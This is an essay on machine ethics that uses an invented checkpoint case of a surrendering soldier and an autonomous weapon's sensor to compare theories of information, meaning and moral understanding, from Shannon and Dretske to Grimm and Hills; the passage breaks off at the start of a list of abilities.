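# Information, Meaning and Understanding in Machines Designed to Act Ethically

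## What is being equated with what?

Machine ethics is the attempt to build machines whose decisions meet moral standards. It belongs partly to computer science and partly to moral philosophy. In *Why Machine Ethics?*, Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) distinguished it from computer ethics, which is about what people do with computers rather than what the machines themselves do. In one of their examples, Colin Allen drove from Texas to California and tried to buy fuel with a credit card. The card company's computer detected a purchase almost 2,000 miles from his home, with no earlier purchases along the route, and flagged his account as suspicious. A human agent listened to his explanation and removed the flag. Little harm resulted, but Allen, Wallach and Smit asked how people would feel if a medical system refused someone a life-saving operation in the same way.

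Researchers have since designed machines to take moral considerations into account. In *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) counted 48, some built and others only specified in enough detail that someone could build them. Most of this work leaves open whether a machine could really be a moral agent. Allen and colleagues put off that question and described the engineering task as getting machines to act "as if" they were moral agents. They said nobody could yet answer whether moral judgement requires a grasp of what symbols and language mean, and they disagreed among themselves about whether a computer with the right program would have a mind.

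### Why weapons became the hardest case

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), describes the mechanism. Sensors measure properties such as heat, shape, speed or weight, and the weapon applies force when the measurements match a "target profile", a general description of a kind of target. The person who activated the weapon therefore does not know exactly what it will strike, or when or where.

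A landmine satisfies this definition, which doesn't depend on how clever the weapon is. A remotely piloted drone may fall outside it because, as Anews pointed out in *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), a human operator may make all the decisions about its targets. A United Nations expert group took a similar position in its December 2025 draft, the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), and added that a weapon still counts if a human set the parameters of its targets beforehand.

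Some governments have defined autonomous weapons quite differently. Taddeo and Blanchard (2022), in *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, collected twelve official or semi-official definitions. The British one covers only a system "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". Canada's defence department wrote of a system's "understanding of the world, itself, and the situation", and NATO of "acquired knowledge". Taddeo and Blanchard objected that no existing system had the capacities in the British definition, so a government could promise never to build such weapons without giving anything up. Their paper came out a few months before ChatGPT, and people now argue about whether a language model that follows instructions understands them. The objection also shows that the choice of word has practical consequences, since the British definition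 covers many machines if "understanding" means processing information in a suitable way, but may cover none if the word means more than that.

Weapons are hard for machine ethics because protection under the law of war depends on facts that a target profile captures badly. An attacker must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and take precautions. Another ICRC paper, the *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), gives the example of a civilian bus that carried soldiers for a while and then went back to carrying only civilians. The bus looks the same in either use. People are harder still, since a combatant can become protected within seconds by falling wounded or surrendering. According to the ICRC position paper, armed forces now typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships,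 mostly where no civilians are present and with a human supervising.

The debate over going further dates from the early 2000s and continues today. It intensified in 2012, when the US Department of Defense issued a directive on these weapons and Human Rights Watch published a report against them. In September 2026 the UN expert group finished three years of work with a report that affirms the need for human judgement and control. By then the text no longer mentioned ethical considerations, as Human Rights Watch noted in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). In November a conference in Geneva gave governments two more years to work out an instrument, which may or may not be binding.

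### Some working definitions

Philosophers dispute the meanings of nearly all the terms that follow, but a discussion needs working definitions. Suppose a mother takes her son's temperature and the thermometer shows 39.4°C.

Data are recorded differences that no one has yet interpreted, such as the digits on the display or the change in voltage that produced them. Claude Shannon measured the quantity of information in a message by how improbable the message is. A message with probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) bits, so a reading that occurs half the time carries one bit and a reading that occurs once in 1,024 times carries ten. An equally rare reading from a freezer also carries ten, so the number of bits cannot be used to tell which reading came from a child. Semantic information is information that something is the case, here that the boy's temperature is 39.4 degrees. Meaning is what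 a sign, sentence or reading is about, together with what it conveys about that subject. The same three digits on a petrol pump would be about litres of fuel.

Knowledge is true belief that is well founded and not true by luck. If the thermometer jammed at 39.4 last winter and the boy happens to have that temperature tonight, his mother's belief about his temperature is true, but it isn't knowledge. Understanding is a grasp of how facts are connected and why they hold, and someone who has it can explain them and cope with new cases. A mother who understands the fever can explain why a pill lowers the temperature without curing the infection, and she has some idea what a rash the next morning might mean.

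The moral significance of a fact is the way it counts for or against an action. For example, a boy's illness counts against leaving him alone for the evening. Moral understanding is a grasp of why an action is right or wrong, which is different from knowing that it is. A babysitter might stay with the boy only because his mother, whom she trusts, told her that leaving would be wrong. She may then know that leaving would be wrong but have little idea why.

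### The checkpoint case

In an invented wartime case, a soldier and a sensor monitor the road to a checkpoint. The sensor records "adult male, rifle, 150 metres, approaching". The soldier sees the same man holding his rifle by the barrel, takes him to be surrendering, and does not fire.

Every entry in the log is true, but the entries fit a man coming to attack as well as a man coming to surrender, and the law treats those two men in opposite ways. Article 36, a British non-profit, states in *Targeting people* (2019) that anyone who has clearly expressed an intention to surrender is protected from attack, and that an attacker must do everything feasible to check that a target is not protected. The soldier could be wrong, because men have faked surrender before. The case does not assume that soldiers are generally better than machines at telling the difference.

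So far, the case shows only that a thin description leaves out facts that a fuller one includes. A better sensor could also log the grip, where the muzzle points, how fast the man is walking and whether his free hand is open, and a programmer could add a rule that treats a rifle held by the barrel as a sign of surrender. The argument depends on whether anything is still missing once the log holds all the facts.

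"All the facts" can mean just every physical measurement, such as positions, angles, speeds and temperatures, or it can also include the fact that the man is surrendering. On the narrow reading, someone or something still has to work out from the measurements that he is surrendering. On the wide reading, that step has already been taken, perhaps by whoever labelled the images that trained the sensor, and the remaining question is whether a machine with the entry "surrendering" in its log has thereby understood anything.

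Both sorts of worry appear in the public debate. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the ICRC, raised one at the start of the Geneva talks, in a report by the American radio station WGCU, *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026). She said that weapons using current technology cannot understand "contextual signals" as a human does, and so may fail to tell a man who is fighting from one who wants to surrender. That claim is about present machines, and progress could make it false. Five days later, another station, KIOS, quoted her in *Killer robots* (2026) on having an algorithm determine life-and-death decisions: "That's not something that you can fix with better technology." Taddeo and Blanchard make the same distinction. More refined weapons might one day meet certain requirements of the law, at least in theory, but the objection from human dignity applies however refined the weapon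 is.

### Three equations and a further question

The claim that a machine with enough information would see what the soldier sees combines several steps, each of which can fail separately.

One step equates information with meaning. If that is right, a system that has logged the grip, along with everything else about the scene, already has the grip's meaning. Bernd Carsten Stahl, who works on the ethics of information systems, has argued instead that computers process information without access to its meaning and so cannot be moral agents. The checkpoint example does not settle the question by itself. Holding a rifle by the barrel signals surrender only because people on both sides recognise it as a signal, and it is not obvious whether that shared practice is something beyond information or just a great deal more of it.

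A separate step equates knowledge with understanding. Suppose a recruit behind the checkpoint wall cannot see the road, but his sergeant can and tells him by radio that the man is surrendering. The recruit now knows this on good authority, but he cannot explain what about the man shows it. If the radio failed and the next man came with his rifle slung on his back and a white shirt tied to a stick, the recruit might well not recognize the surrender. A machine with a very accurate surrender detector could be in much the same position, or it could be better placed than the recruit if whatever makes the detector accurate also works for signs it has never encountered. One has to examine the machine to find out which is the case.

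The remaining equation is between understanding a situation and grasping its moral significance. A sniper on the roof may understand that the man is surrendering, predict his next ten steps, and still think of him as an easy shot. He may see that the surrender counts against firing and ignore it, in which case he grasps its moral significance and has some other fault. Or he may not see the surrender as a reason to hold fire at all. If people of the second kind exist, someone can understand a situation completely, in the ordinary sense, and still miss its moral significance. Some philosophers would reply that this sniper has not understood the situation completely, because to surrender is to ask to be spared.

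Even if all three equations are false, right conduct might not require any of this. Suppose a gun always holds fire when it detects a rifle held by the barrel, but nothing in the gun understands why. It spares the same man the soldier spares, and the man has good reason to be satisfied. The missing understanding might still matter if it leads to bad decisions in situations that no programmer foresaw. What sort of thing makes the decision might also matter in itself, which seems to be Hinds's view.

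### How much a designer claims

Designers of ethical machines make different claims about them. The usual scale for comparing these claims comes from the philosopher James Moor, who explained it for general readers in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*. The last column of the table applies this scale to the checkpoint.

| Level | What it takes | Moor's example | At the checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical-impact agent | Its actions have good or bad consequences, intended or not | A watch that gets its owner to appointments on time | A mine in the road |
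| Implicit ethical agent | Its design has safety or security built in | A cash machine that checks the balance before it pays out | A gun that locks when it points at the nearby clinic |
| Explicit ethical agent | It identifies ethical information in varied situations and works out what to do, even when principles conflict | The robots in Isaac Asimov's stories, which consult three laws | A gun that checks each shot against coded rules, as the roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed with his "ethical governor" |
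| Full ethical agent | It makes ethical judgements and has consciousness, intentionality (thoughts that are about things) and free will | A normal adult human | The soldier |

The levels are less distinct than they look in a table. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, allowed that implicit and explicit agents may sometimes differ only in degree. The gun with the coded rules is itself a doubtful case, since a machine that applies a few fixed prohibitions may be far from able to work out what to do when principles conflict.

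Moor advised designers to aim for the explicit level, where the three equations matter most. He hoped for robots that act from ethical principles, "on the basis of a moral understanding", rather than merely conform to them. But in the 2007 version an explicit agent need only have general principles "or at least act as if it had" them, which is a much weaker requirement. He answers the objection that a robot without consciousness cannot really do ethics by saying that the robot needs to receive all the necessary information and process it acceptably, as a chess program does with a chess position. He is now treating moral understanding as information plus processing. He may be right that nothing more is needed, and chess programs do play very well. But a chess program starts from a position that someone has already described in the terms that matter to chess, whereas the log at the checkpoint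 had no entry for surrender.

Moor's critics have mostly objected to the word "agent". Tolmeijer and colleagues complain that he never defines a moral agent, and they cite a stricter definition by the philosopher Kenneth Himma, on which a moral agent must choose freely, deliberate about what it ought to do, and understand moral rules as well as apply them correctly. Wandmacher (2016), in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, argues that the weaker kinds are not agents at all, in which case the lower rows of the table describe equipment. The scale is still useful for sorting claims. In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot*, a robot builder uses Moor's categories to assess how close his own robot, which simulates the consequences of its actions, comes to moral agency.

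## Is meaning anything more than information?

Claude Shannon founded the mathematical study of information by leaving meaning out of it. He studied how a telegraph or telephone could reproduce in one place a message that someone had selected in another. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Shannon (1948) granted that messages often mean something but called this "irrelevant to the engineering problem". An engineer building a telephone line doesn't know what callers will say, so the line has to carry any message they might choose. To design it, the engineer needs to know which messages are possible and how probable each one is.

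### Counting bits at the checkpoint

Suppose the sensor at the checkpoint can send four messages, and "armed" covers only armed men who are not surrendering. A message with probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) bits, also called its surprisal.

| Message | Probability | Surprisal in bits | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| No one | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| Unarmed | 1/4 | 2 | 10 |
| Armed | 1/8 | 3 | 110 |
| Surrendering | 1/8 | 3 | 111 |

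The entropy, H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, is the average surprisal, with each message weighted by how often it occurs:

H = (1/2 × 1) + (1/4 × 2) + (1/8 × 3) + (1/8 × 3) = 1.75 bits

Shannon used the same four probabilities for the letters A to D, and the codes in the last column are his. Common messages get short codes, so the sensor sends 1.75 binary digits on average, where a fixed-length code would need two. Shannon proved that no code can bring the average below the entropy, which is a good reason to take the formula seriously as a measure.

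"Armed" and "surrendering" carry three bits each, though the first may permit the soldier to fire and the second forbids it. If someone swapped their two codes, every number in the table would stay the same. That is not a defect, because bits measure only quantity, but a designer who tries to preserve as many bits as possible may end up protecting the wrong distinctions. Suppose fog stops the sensor from separating armed men from surrendering ones, so that it sends one message for both. That loses one bit on a quarter of occasions, or 0.25 bits on average. If a fault merged "no one" with "unarmed" instead, the average loss would be about 0.69 bits. Measured in bits, the second failure is nearly three times as bad, but the fog is the one likely to get a surrendering man shot.

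The mathematician Warren Weaver wrote an introduction to the theory for a wider public. In *Brief Excerpts from Warren Weaver’s Introduction*, he warned that information in this sense "must not be confused with meaning", since a meaningful message and a piece of nonsense can contain equal amounts of it. He added that the engineering might still matter to meaning, and the fog example shows how. When the sensor sends the same signal for both men, nobody receiving it can use it to tell them apart, however well they understand surrender.

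### Measuring what a sentence rules out

The philosophers Rudolf Carnap and Yehoshua Bar-Hillel noticed that people kept drawing conclusions about meaning from a theory that had deliberately excluded it. In *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information* (1952), they proposed a separate theory for the content of sentences. They argued that a sentence conveys information by ruling out ways the world might have been.

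They illustrated it with a census of three people, *a*, *b* and *c*, which records only whether each is male or female and young or old. Each person can be in one of four conditions, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible states of the community. The sentence "*a* is a young man and *b* is a young woman" leaves four of these open, one for each condition *c* might be in, and rules out the other 60. The content of the sentence is the set of states it rules out. Two numbers then measure how much content there is:

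cont(*s*) = 1 − *p*(*s*)

inf(*s*) = log₂(1/*p*(*s*))

Here *p* is a logical probability, which depends on the possible states rather than on how often anything has happened. If all 64 states count equally, the sentence about *a* and *b* has probability 4/64, so its cont is about 0.94 and its inf is four bits. "*a* is a woman" rules out half the states, so its cont is 0.5 and its inf is one bit.

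The second formula looks just like Shannon's, but the theory as a whole can distinguish messages by their content, which his cannot. "Armed" and "surrendering" differ in content because they rule out different states of the road, even if they rule out equally many. But the theory doesn't explain how a signal comes to have content at all. M stands for "male" in the census because Carnap and Bar-Hillel decided that it would, and they openly presuppose a language whose terms already have meanings. Likewise, someone at the checkpoint must have settled that 111 is the code for surrender before anyone can work out which states it excludes.

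Oddly, their measure also assigns the most information to contradictions. A sentence that is true in every state, such as "17 × 19 = 323", rules nothing out and carries no semantic information, while a contradiction rules out every state. If two faulty sensors produce "the man is armed" and "the man is not armed", and the log joins the two entries with "and", the result has a cont of 1 and an infinite inf. Carnap and Bar-Hillel accepted this. They wrote that a self-contradictory sentence "is too informative to be true", and they had never meant semantic information to imply truth. The result seems right as a measure of how much a sentence claims, because a contradiction claims too much, but it is useless as a measure of what a guard could learn from the log.

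### Does information have to be true?

Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information, attributed the problem to the neglect of truth. On the standard definition, well-formed, meaningful data count as semantic information whether they are true or false. Floridi (2005), in *Is Semantic Information Meaningful Data?*, argued that they must also be true. In *How to account for information*, he compares false information to a false friend, since neither is a real instance of what it is called.

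He also replaced the measure. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* (2005), a statement's informativeness is 1 − Θ², where Θ is its distance from an exact description of the situation. An exact description has a distance of 0 and scores 1. A true statement vague enough to have a distance of 0.5 scores 0.75. Statements that are true whatever happens have a distance of 1 and contradictions have a distance of −1, so both score 0. The two faulty sensors therefore no longer produce infinite information.

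Whether information must be true remains controversial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a caterer for an event that exactly 200 people will attend. "There will be 201" is false and "there will be between 100 and 200" is true, but the caterer would much rather have the false statement. Floridi can accept this, because he distinguishes being informative from being information and holds that only true statements are information. Others use measures of closeness to the truth, which let a false statement carry information if it is nearly right. *False Information* quotes the logician Michael Dunn's suggestion that Floridi might defend himself by comparing false information to artificial flowers. The paper defends counting false information as information by comparing philosophers' use of the word to botanists' use of "fruit", which covers tomatoes, and adds that anyone who dislikes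 this can call the true kind "premium" information.

That concession makes the dispute look largely verbal. Both sides agree that a log entry describing an unarmed man as "armed" is false, and that it means the man is armed. Neither side can use the definition of information to explain why the entry means that, since the definition already requires information to be meaningful. But the requirement of truth matters once someone tries to derive meaning from information, as Fred Dretske did.

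### Information without an interpreter

In *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, Dretske (1983) looked for a kind of information that exists in nature whether or not anyone notices it. Tracks in the snow, for example, carry information about the animals in the wood even if nobody walks there. Many cognitive scientists thought instead that minds impose information on meaningless events. Dretske rejected this view because, if there is no information until a mind interprets something, information cannot help philosophers explain how minds came to interpret anything.

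On his definition, a signal *r* carries the information that *s* is F if and only if the probability that *s* is F is 1 given *r* and *k*, but less than 1 given *k* alone, where *k* is what the receiver already knows. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank only if the probability of petrol, given the reading, is 1. The connection between the signal and what it indicates must also be lawful, so a thermometer carries information about the temperature of its own room but not about a room next door that happens to be equally warm.

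Requiring a probability of 1 is strict, and Dretske gave three arguments for it. First, if 0.9 were enough, a signal could carry the information that a man is armed and the information that he is hostile, at 0.91 each, without carrying the information that he is both. Second, information could be lost in transmission. If one signal makes a second 0.91 probable, and the second makes a fact 0.91 probable, the first may make the fact only about 0.83 probable, even though each step met the 0.9 threshold. Third, someone who blindly draws a ball from a bag of 94 red balls and six white ones does not know that it is red, and it would be strange to say that she has the information that it is.

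The philosopher Patrick Suppes thought Dretske's requirement of a probability of 1 was unrealistic. In *Probability and information*, he pointed out that even the counters physicists use to detect particles sometimes click when no particle is there and sometimes miss one that is, so by Dretske's definition a click would not carry the information that a particle had arrived. It seemed absurd to him to say that such experiments convey no information. He also accepted that information decays as it passes from one source to another, because people expect this and allow for it. Dretske's defence is that only relevant alternatives count, so a remote chance of a broken gauge need not bring the probability below 1, but it isn't clear who decides which alternatives are relevant. Suppes seems to me the better guide for a weapon's sensor, since nobody should design one on the assumption that it makes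 no mistakes.

Dretske himself warned against confusing information with meaning. When Herman says that he won't come to the party, his words mean that he won't come. They may also carry the information that he speaks English, or that he dislikes the host, but they don't mean either of those things. On Dretske's definition, a signal can carry the information that something is so only if it is so. A statement can mean something false, so Herman's words still mean that he won't come even if he does.

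### How can a state be wrong?

An account of meaning has to allow for mistakes, because people often have false beliefs and a checkpoint log can contain false entries. If a state means whatever information it carries, and information is always true, then no state can mean anything false, so an account based only on information leaves out something essential.

Saying that a state means whatever usually causes it doesn't explain how the state can be wrong. A rifle detector might also go off when a man on crutches approaches at dusk. Its signal would then correlate very reliably with "a rifle, or crutches at dusk". If the signal means that, it is correct when the man on crutches sets it off, and by the same reasoning it is correct whatever sets it off. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, after the "or".

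One solution comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with a thought about cats that small dogs sometimes cause. On Fodor's view, the thought means "cat" rather than "cat or dog" because dogs cause it only because cats do, while cats could cause it even if dogs never did. This gives the right answer for the detector if crutches trigger it only because they resemble rifles. It gives no clear answer if the detector responds to anything long and thin, since neither cause then depends on the other.

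Dretske and Ruth Millikan, another American philosopher, appealed to function instead. A heart in cardiac arrest still has the function of pumping blood, because pumping blood is why animals came to have hearts. That is why we can say the heart has failed. If a state can have the function of indicating something, it can also fail to do so, and that failure is an error.

For Dretske, a belief gets its function from learning. Suppose a child learns to recognise ducks at a pond, where her father corrects her when she points at a goose. Some structure in her brain comes to carry the information that a duck is present, and she keeps the structure because it carries that information. Later, a wooden decoy activates the same structure. This time the structure doesn't carry that information, since there is no duck, but its function is still to indicate ducks, so the child falsely believes she is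 looking at one. The content of her belief is the information that the structure developed to carry.

Millikan's version relies more on what happens after the signal. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, illustrates it with monkeys' alarm calls. One monkey produces the call and others, its "consumers", respond. The call means whatever circumstance would make their response appropriate to the monkeys' survival. If they run up a tree, the call means something like "there's a predator on the ground". It can mean this even if nine calls out of ten are false alarms, because running up a tree unnecessarily does much less harm than staying on the ground with a leopard. Godfrey-Smith (1998), in *Semantics, teleological (teleosemantics)*, counts this ability to explain error and unreliable signals among the main advantages of such theories.

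A state that fails at its function is wrong, but not morally wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes the norms in these theories as descriptive rather than prescriptive. They concern what a thing is for and don't give anyone a reason to act. A detector that never missed a surrender would fully meet these norms even if its owner used it to find and shoot surrendering men.

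The main objection is that, on these theories, an organism's past affects the content of its present thoughts. Godfrey-Smith notes that many philosophers find this hard to believe. Suppose lightning happens to assemble an atom-for-atom duplicate of the soldier at the checkpoint. The duplicate looks at the man with the rifle and holds fire, just as the soldier does. But nothing in him has evolved or learned to do anything, so his brain states have no functions, and on a strict reading he isn't thinking about surrender or anything else.

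Defenders can answer that history matters in this way elsewhere. For example, a perfect forgery of a banknote isn't money, because of where it came from. I doubt this comparison settles much, since what counts as money depends on what other people will recognise, whereas the duplicate's thoughts don't seem to depend on anyone else. But our intuitions about a man assembled by lightning are weak evidence too. More ordinary objections are that a thought nobody has had before has no history of its own, and that the same state may serve several functions. Kingsbury, in *A Proper Understanding of Millikan*, argues that the details of Millikan's theory answer these. A new thought, for instance, might get its content from the function of the older mechanism that produced it.

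### What does "combatant" mean when a classifier prints it?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories. Suppose one was trained on photographs labeled by soldiers, who used "combatant" to mean a fighter they could legally attack. In service, the classifier is correct for 97 of every 100 men it labels "combatant".

Shannon's theory measures the output in bits without specifying its meaning. If the label appears on one image in eight, it carries three bits, and it would still carry three if the programmer had replaced the word with "banana". On Carnap and Bar-Hillel's theory, the sentence "this man is a combatant" has content, but it has it as a sentence of English, whose meaning comes from the people who speak the language. Floridi would count the 97 correct outputs as semantic information, but not the three mistakes. All 100 are meaningful data, again because somebody has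 given the label a meaning.

Dretske's condition is stricter, because it requires a probability of 1. The probability that a man is a combatant, given the label, is 0.97, so the label never carries the information that he is one, even when he is. Suppes would say it carries partial information, and an officer deciding how far to trust it would presumably agree.

The theories of function make the best case that the classifier's output has a meaning of its own. Training adjusts the connections in the program, keeping the changes that improve the match between its outputs and the labels. Dretske was writing about brains and wanted to explain why people are sources of meaning and television sets are not, but a classifier trained this way resembles the child at the pond more than it resembles a television set. If training gives the output the function of indicating combatants, then "combatant"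 is false when the program applies it to the surrendering man.

But it is hard to say what the training was for. Suppose that in the photographs all the men with rifles were combatants, all the others were civilians, and nobody was surrendering. A second team labels the same photographs "rifle" and "no rifle", which sorts them into the same two groups. If both teams also start from the same settings and use the pictures in the same order, their programs will be identical. Both programs will give the positive output for the man who holds his rifle by the barrel, but the second team's will be right about him and the first team's will be wrong.

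Someone who accepts the theory has to choose between two views. Perhaps the intentions of the people who chose the labels determine what the output means, just as a thermometer's makers determine what its digits mean. Or perhaps only the training counts, and then there is no fact about whether the output means "combatant" or "man with a rifle". The second view is worrying in practice because the surrendering man is the case on which the two meanings differ.

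Millikan's approach offers another way to decide what the output means, by looking at what uses it. If the output triggers a gun, it may mean "someone who may be shot", but if it opens a locker where visitors must leave their weapons, it may mean "man with a rifle". I find this plausible, but firing at the right targets doesn't help a gun survive. The gun's purpose comes from its designers, as a tin opener's does, so the output's meaning still depends on their intentions. Those intentions would matter less if the whole system kept learning from the results of its actions.

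On these theories, the output does have a meaning, though perhaps a rather indefinite one that derives largely from people. This is far from showing that the machine understands what the output means. Whether it does is the issue for those who equate meaning with use, for researchers on grounding, and for the philosopher John Searle, whose Chinese Room argument holds that following rules is not enough for understanding.

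### Information as a source of meaning

A false entry shows that meaning and information are different, at least in Dretske's sense of information. An entry that wrongly describes a man on crutches as "armed" means that he is armed but carries no information that he is. The two identical programs also suggest this difference, since their outputs have the same relation to the world but may still mean different things.

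But information does help to produce meaning. If the soldiers had labelled their photographs by tossing a coin, the labels would have carried no information about who was a combatant, and no amount of training on them could have given the program the function of indicating combatants. Dretske called information the raw material from which minds are made, which is apt because a raw material isn't the same as what people make from it.

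A machine can't turn information into meaning just by storing more of it. A critic might say that whatever has to be added is itself information, since the history of a signal and the ways people use it are facts that a machine can store. But storing a description of a practice is different from having the practice. Someone could load the machine with a complete history of surrender, including how armies came to recognise a rifle held by the barrel. The gesture would mean surrender even without that record, because soldiers on both sides act on it. A program could also have a state that means "surrendering" because of its training, yet contain no record of that training.

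So Stahl is right that information isn't meaning, but it doesn't follow that computers only ever process information without its meaning. To find out what "combatant" means in a particular machine, one would have to examine the photographs it learned from, the people who labelled them, and the effects of its output.

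## Is moral understanding more than moral knowledge?

Suppose the word "surrendering" in the checkpoint log means that the man is surrendering, and the entry is true and well founded. A reader can then know that he is surrendering and, if they know the law of war, that it would be wrong to shoot him. The recruit behind the wall knew that much from the radio, but he could have explained very little. Philosophers disagree about whether someone like him needs more knowledge or lacks something of a different kind, and they have argued mostly from non-moral examples.

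### The dead gauges

The philosopher Stephen Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, imagines getting into his car and finding all the gauges dead. His mechanic tells him that the ignition switch is bad. Grimm now has an excellent reason to believe that the switch caused the failure, and most people would probably say that he knows why the gauges are dead. But he has no idea how a bad switch could have that effect, so he understands much less than the mechanic does, if he understands at all.

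Telling Grimm more might not help him understand. He compares his case to that of a student who accepts on her teacher's word that a certain proof explains a theorem. The teacher adds that the key is that one number divides another, and she accepts that too. She could keep accepting explanations indefinitely without seeing how the theorem depends on any of them. Philosophers say that she lacks a "grasp" of the proof. Grimm borrows from the philosopher of science James Woodward the idea that someone who grasps how one thing depends on another can say what would have happened if things had been different. The mechanic can say whether a new switch would revive the gauges if the battery were also flat, while Grimm can say only that the gauges would presumably have worked if the switch had.

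The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) similarly contrasts knowing with understanding. You can know that it is raining just by looking, even if you know very little about why it is raining or when it will stop. To understand something, even a spilled coffee, you have to connect it with something else, such as the knee that bumped the table.

Many philosophers of science have assumed that understanding is a kind of knowledge, often knowledge of causes. Around the turn of the century, Catherine Elgin, Linda Zagzebski and Jonathan Kvanvig revived understanding as a topic in the theory of knowledge, and all three denied that it is a kind of knowledge. Pritchard agrees with them in *Knowledge and understanding* (2014), and thinks that people sometimes understand without the relevant knowledge and sometimes have the knowledge without understanding. Grimm defends the older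 view in *Understanding as knowledge of causes* (2014), and argues that the object of this knowledge is primarily a causal relationship in the world rather than a proposition about it.

### Luck, testimony and useful falsehoods

Kvanvig's main argument is about luck. A reader picks up an accurate history of the Comanches. Most of the other books within her reach are full of errors, and she could easily have picked one of those. Many philosophers would deny that she knows what she has read, because she is right only by luck. But she can answer every question about the Comanches and see how the facts fit together, so Kvanvig says she understands their history.

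Grimm replies that the example conflates the reliability of the book with that of the other books nearby. The table compares what Grimm thinks Kvanvig allows with what Grimm himself allows when all the reader's beliefs are true.

| The book | Other books within reach | Kvanvig | Grimm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | Reliable | Knowledge and understanding | Knowledge and understanding |
| Reliable | Unreliable | Understanding only | Both or neither, depending on the details |
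| Unreliable | Either | Understanding only | Neither |

Grimm is convincing about the last row. If the author made everything up and happened to be right, the reader may have worked out a neat explanation, but it is hard to believe that she understands why the actual Comanches dominated the plains. For the middle row, Grimm uses John Hawthorne's example of six children who each pick a book at random and look up the capital of Austria. Only one book has the right answer. When Hawthorne asks people which child knows the capital, they choose the one whose book said "Vienna", although she was lucky to get it. If she had already believed twenty other books full of lies, people would be less inclined to say that she knows. Grimm thinks they would be just as hesitant to say that someone in her position understands something.

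If he is right, luck gives us no reason to separate understanding from knowledge, though it doesn't follow that they are the same thing. The disagreement would matter less to someone buying a weapon. Suppose only one of a company's six sets of photographs was accurately labelled, and the company happened to train its surrender detector on that one. Kvanvig's view suggests this luck wouldn't stop the detector from understanding, if detectors can understand anything. A buyer would still want to know about the luck before ordering the company's next model.

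Another test is whether one person can pass on understanding to another just by telling them. Lawler, in *Understanding Why, Knowing Why, and Cognitive Achievements*, reports Pritchard's view that understanding why is a cognitive achievement in a strong sense and knowing why is not. Roughly, the mechanic succeeds through his own ability, whereas Grimm succeeds because he trusted the mechanic. Grimm replies that you can accept that 2 + 2 = 4 because a teacher told you, or you can see for yourself that it could not be otherwise. You know it in both cases, but in the second you also grasp it. Understanding might likewise be knowledge that involves a grasp. Both sides can therefore agree that accepting someone's word isn't enough for understanding, and the remaining dispute is largely about how to classify the grasp.

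Elgin raises a different problem, that people sometimes understand things through falsehoods. A physics teacher explains the pressure of a gas by treating its molecules as points that have no size and never attract one another. No gas is like that, but the students understand gases better afterwards. Knowledge has to be true, so if understanding can rest on a falsehood, it is not a kind of knowledge. A defender of the older view can reply that a student who understands the lesson doesn't believe that molecules have no size, but knows that their size makes little difference here. That seems right about good students, though many others probably couldn't say when the size would start to matter.

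*Idealization in moral understanding* extends the comparison with science to morality. A sergeant might teach recruits that a man who surrenders is no longer a threat. This isn't strictly true, because some men fake surrender, but the simplification makes it easy to see why surrender should protect anyone. A frightened recruit may act better for having learned the simple version, though he would understand more if he also knew when the rule fails.

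### Eleanor asks a friend

In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), the philosopher Alison Hills describes Eleanor, who likes meat but has recently begun to see that eating it raises moral questions. She asks a friend instead of trying to work out the answers herself, and the friend says that eating meat is wrong. Eleanor knows from experience that this friend is honest and usually right, and takes her word for it.

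Many philosophers feel that Eleanor has fallen short, though nobody would mind if the friend were an accountant and the question were about tax. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, surveys possible reasons: perhaps there is no moral knowledge, or nobody can pass it on by testimony, or relying on others damages character. Her own explanation is that Eleanor doesn't understand why eating meat is wrong, even if she now knows that it is. Hills thinks that a virtuous person is an authority on what is right and, as *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass* quotes her, is "her own moral compass" rather than merely having access to one.

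Others think Eleanor has done nothing wrong. Sreenivasen (2023) holds that there is no "stain" in accepting moral advice from someone who knows what you should do when you don't, and that you should often accept it. *Testimony and moral understanding* (2013) concedes that testimony gives Eleanor knowledge at best, but denies that she would therefore do better to ignore it. She can stop eating meat tonight because her friend said so, and keep thinking about the reasons tomorrow. That seems sensible, since if the friend is right, it doesn't help the animals for Eleanor to wait until she has worked it out for herself. Paulina Sliwa, who has also defended moral testimony, notes that even people who worry about it allow that children may need to take their parents' word for what is right.

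The friend could also explain what happens on a pig farm, listen to Eleanor's objections and answer them, rather than only announce a verdict. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that cooperative testimony, as opposed to testimony that a person simply defers to, can be a source of moral understanding. Hills (2019), in *Moral testimony*, makes a related distinction between two methods of teaching. In transmission, the pupil gets second-hand knowledge by learning from the teacher's word, while in propagation the pupil ends up with first-hand knowledge.

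A designer who loads a machine with correct verdicts is doing something like transmitting them. But part of what troubles people about Eleanor may be that she could have thought the question through and chose not to. A machine that only stores verdicts has no such choice, though it may still be unable to do the same things she can't.

### Six abilities

Hills made a list of what people with moral understanding can do. Amber Riaz (2014), in *Moral understanding and knowledge*, quotes it before arguing against it. Suppose that eating meat is wrong and that the reason is the suffering of animals on farms. If Eleanor understood this, then in the right circumstances she could:

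1. follow someone else's explanation of why eating meat is wrong;
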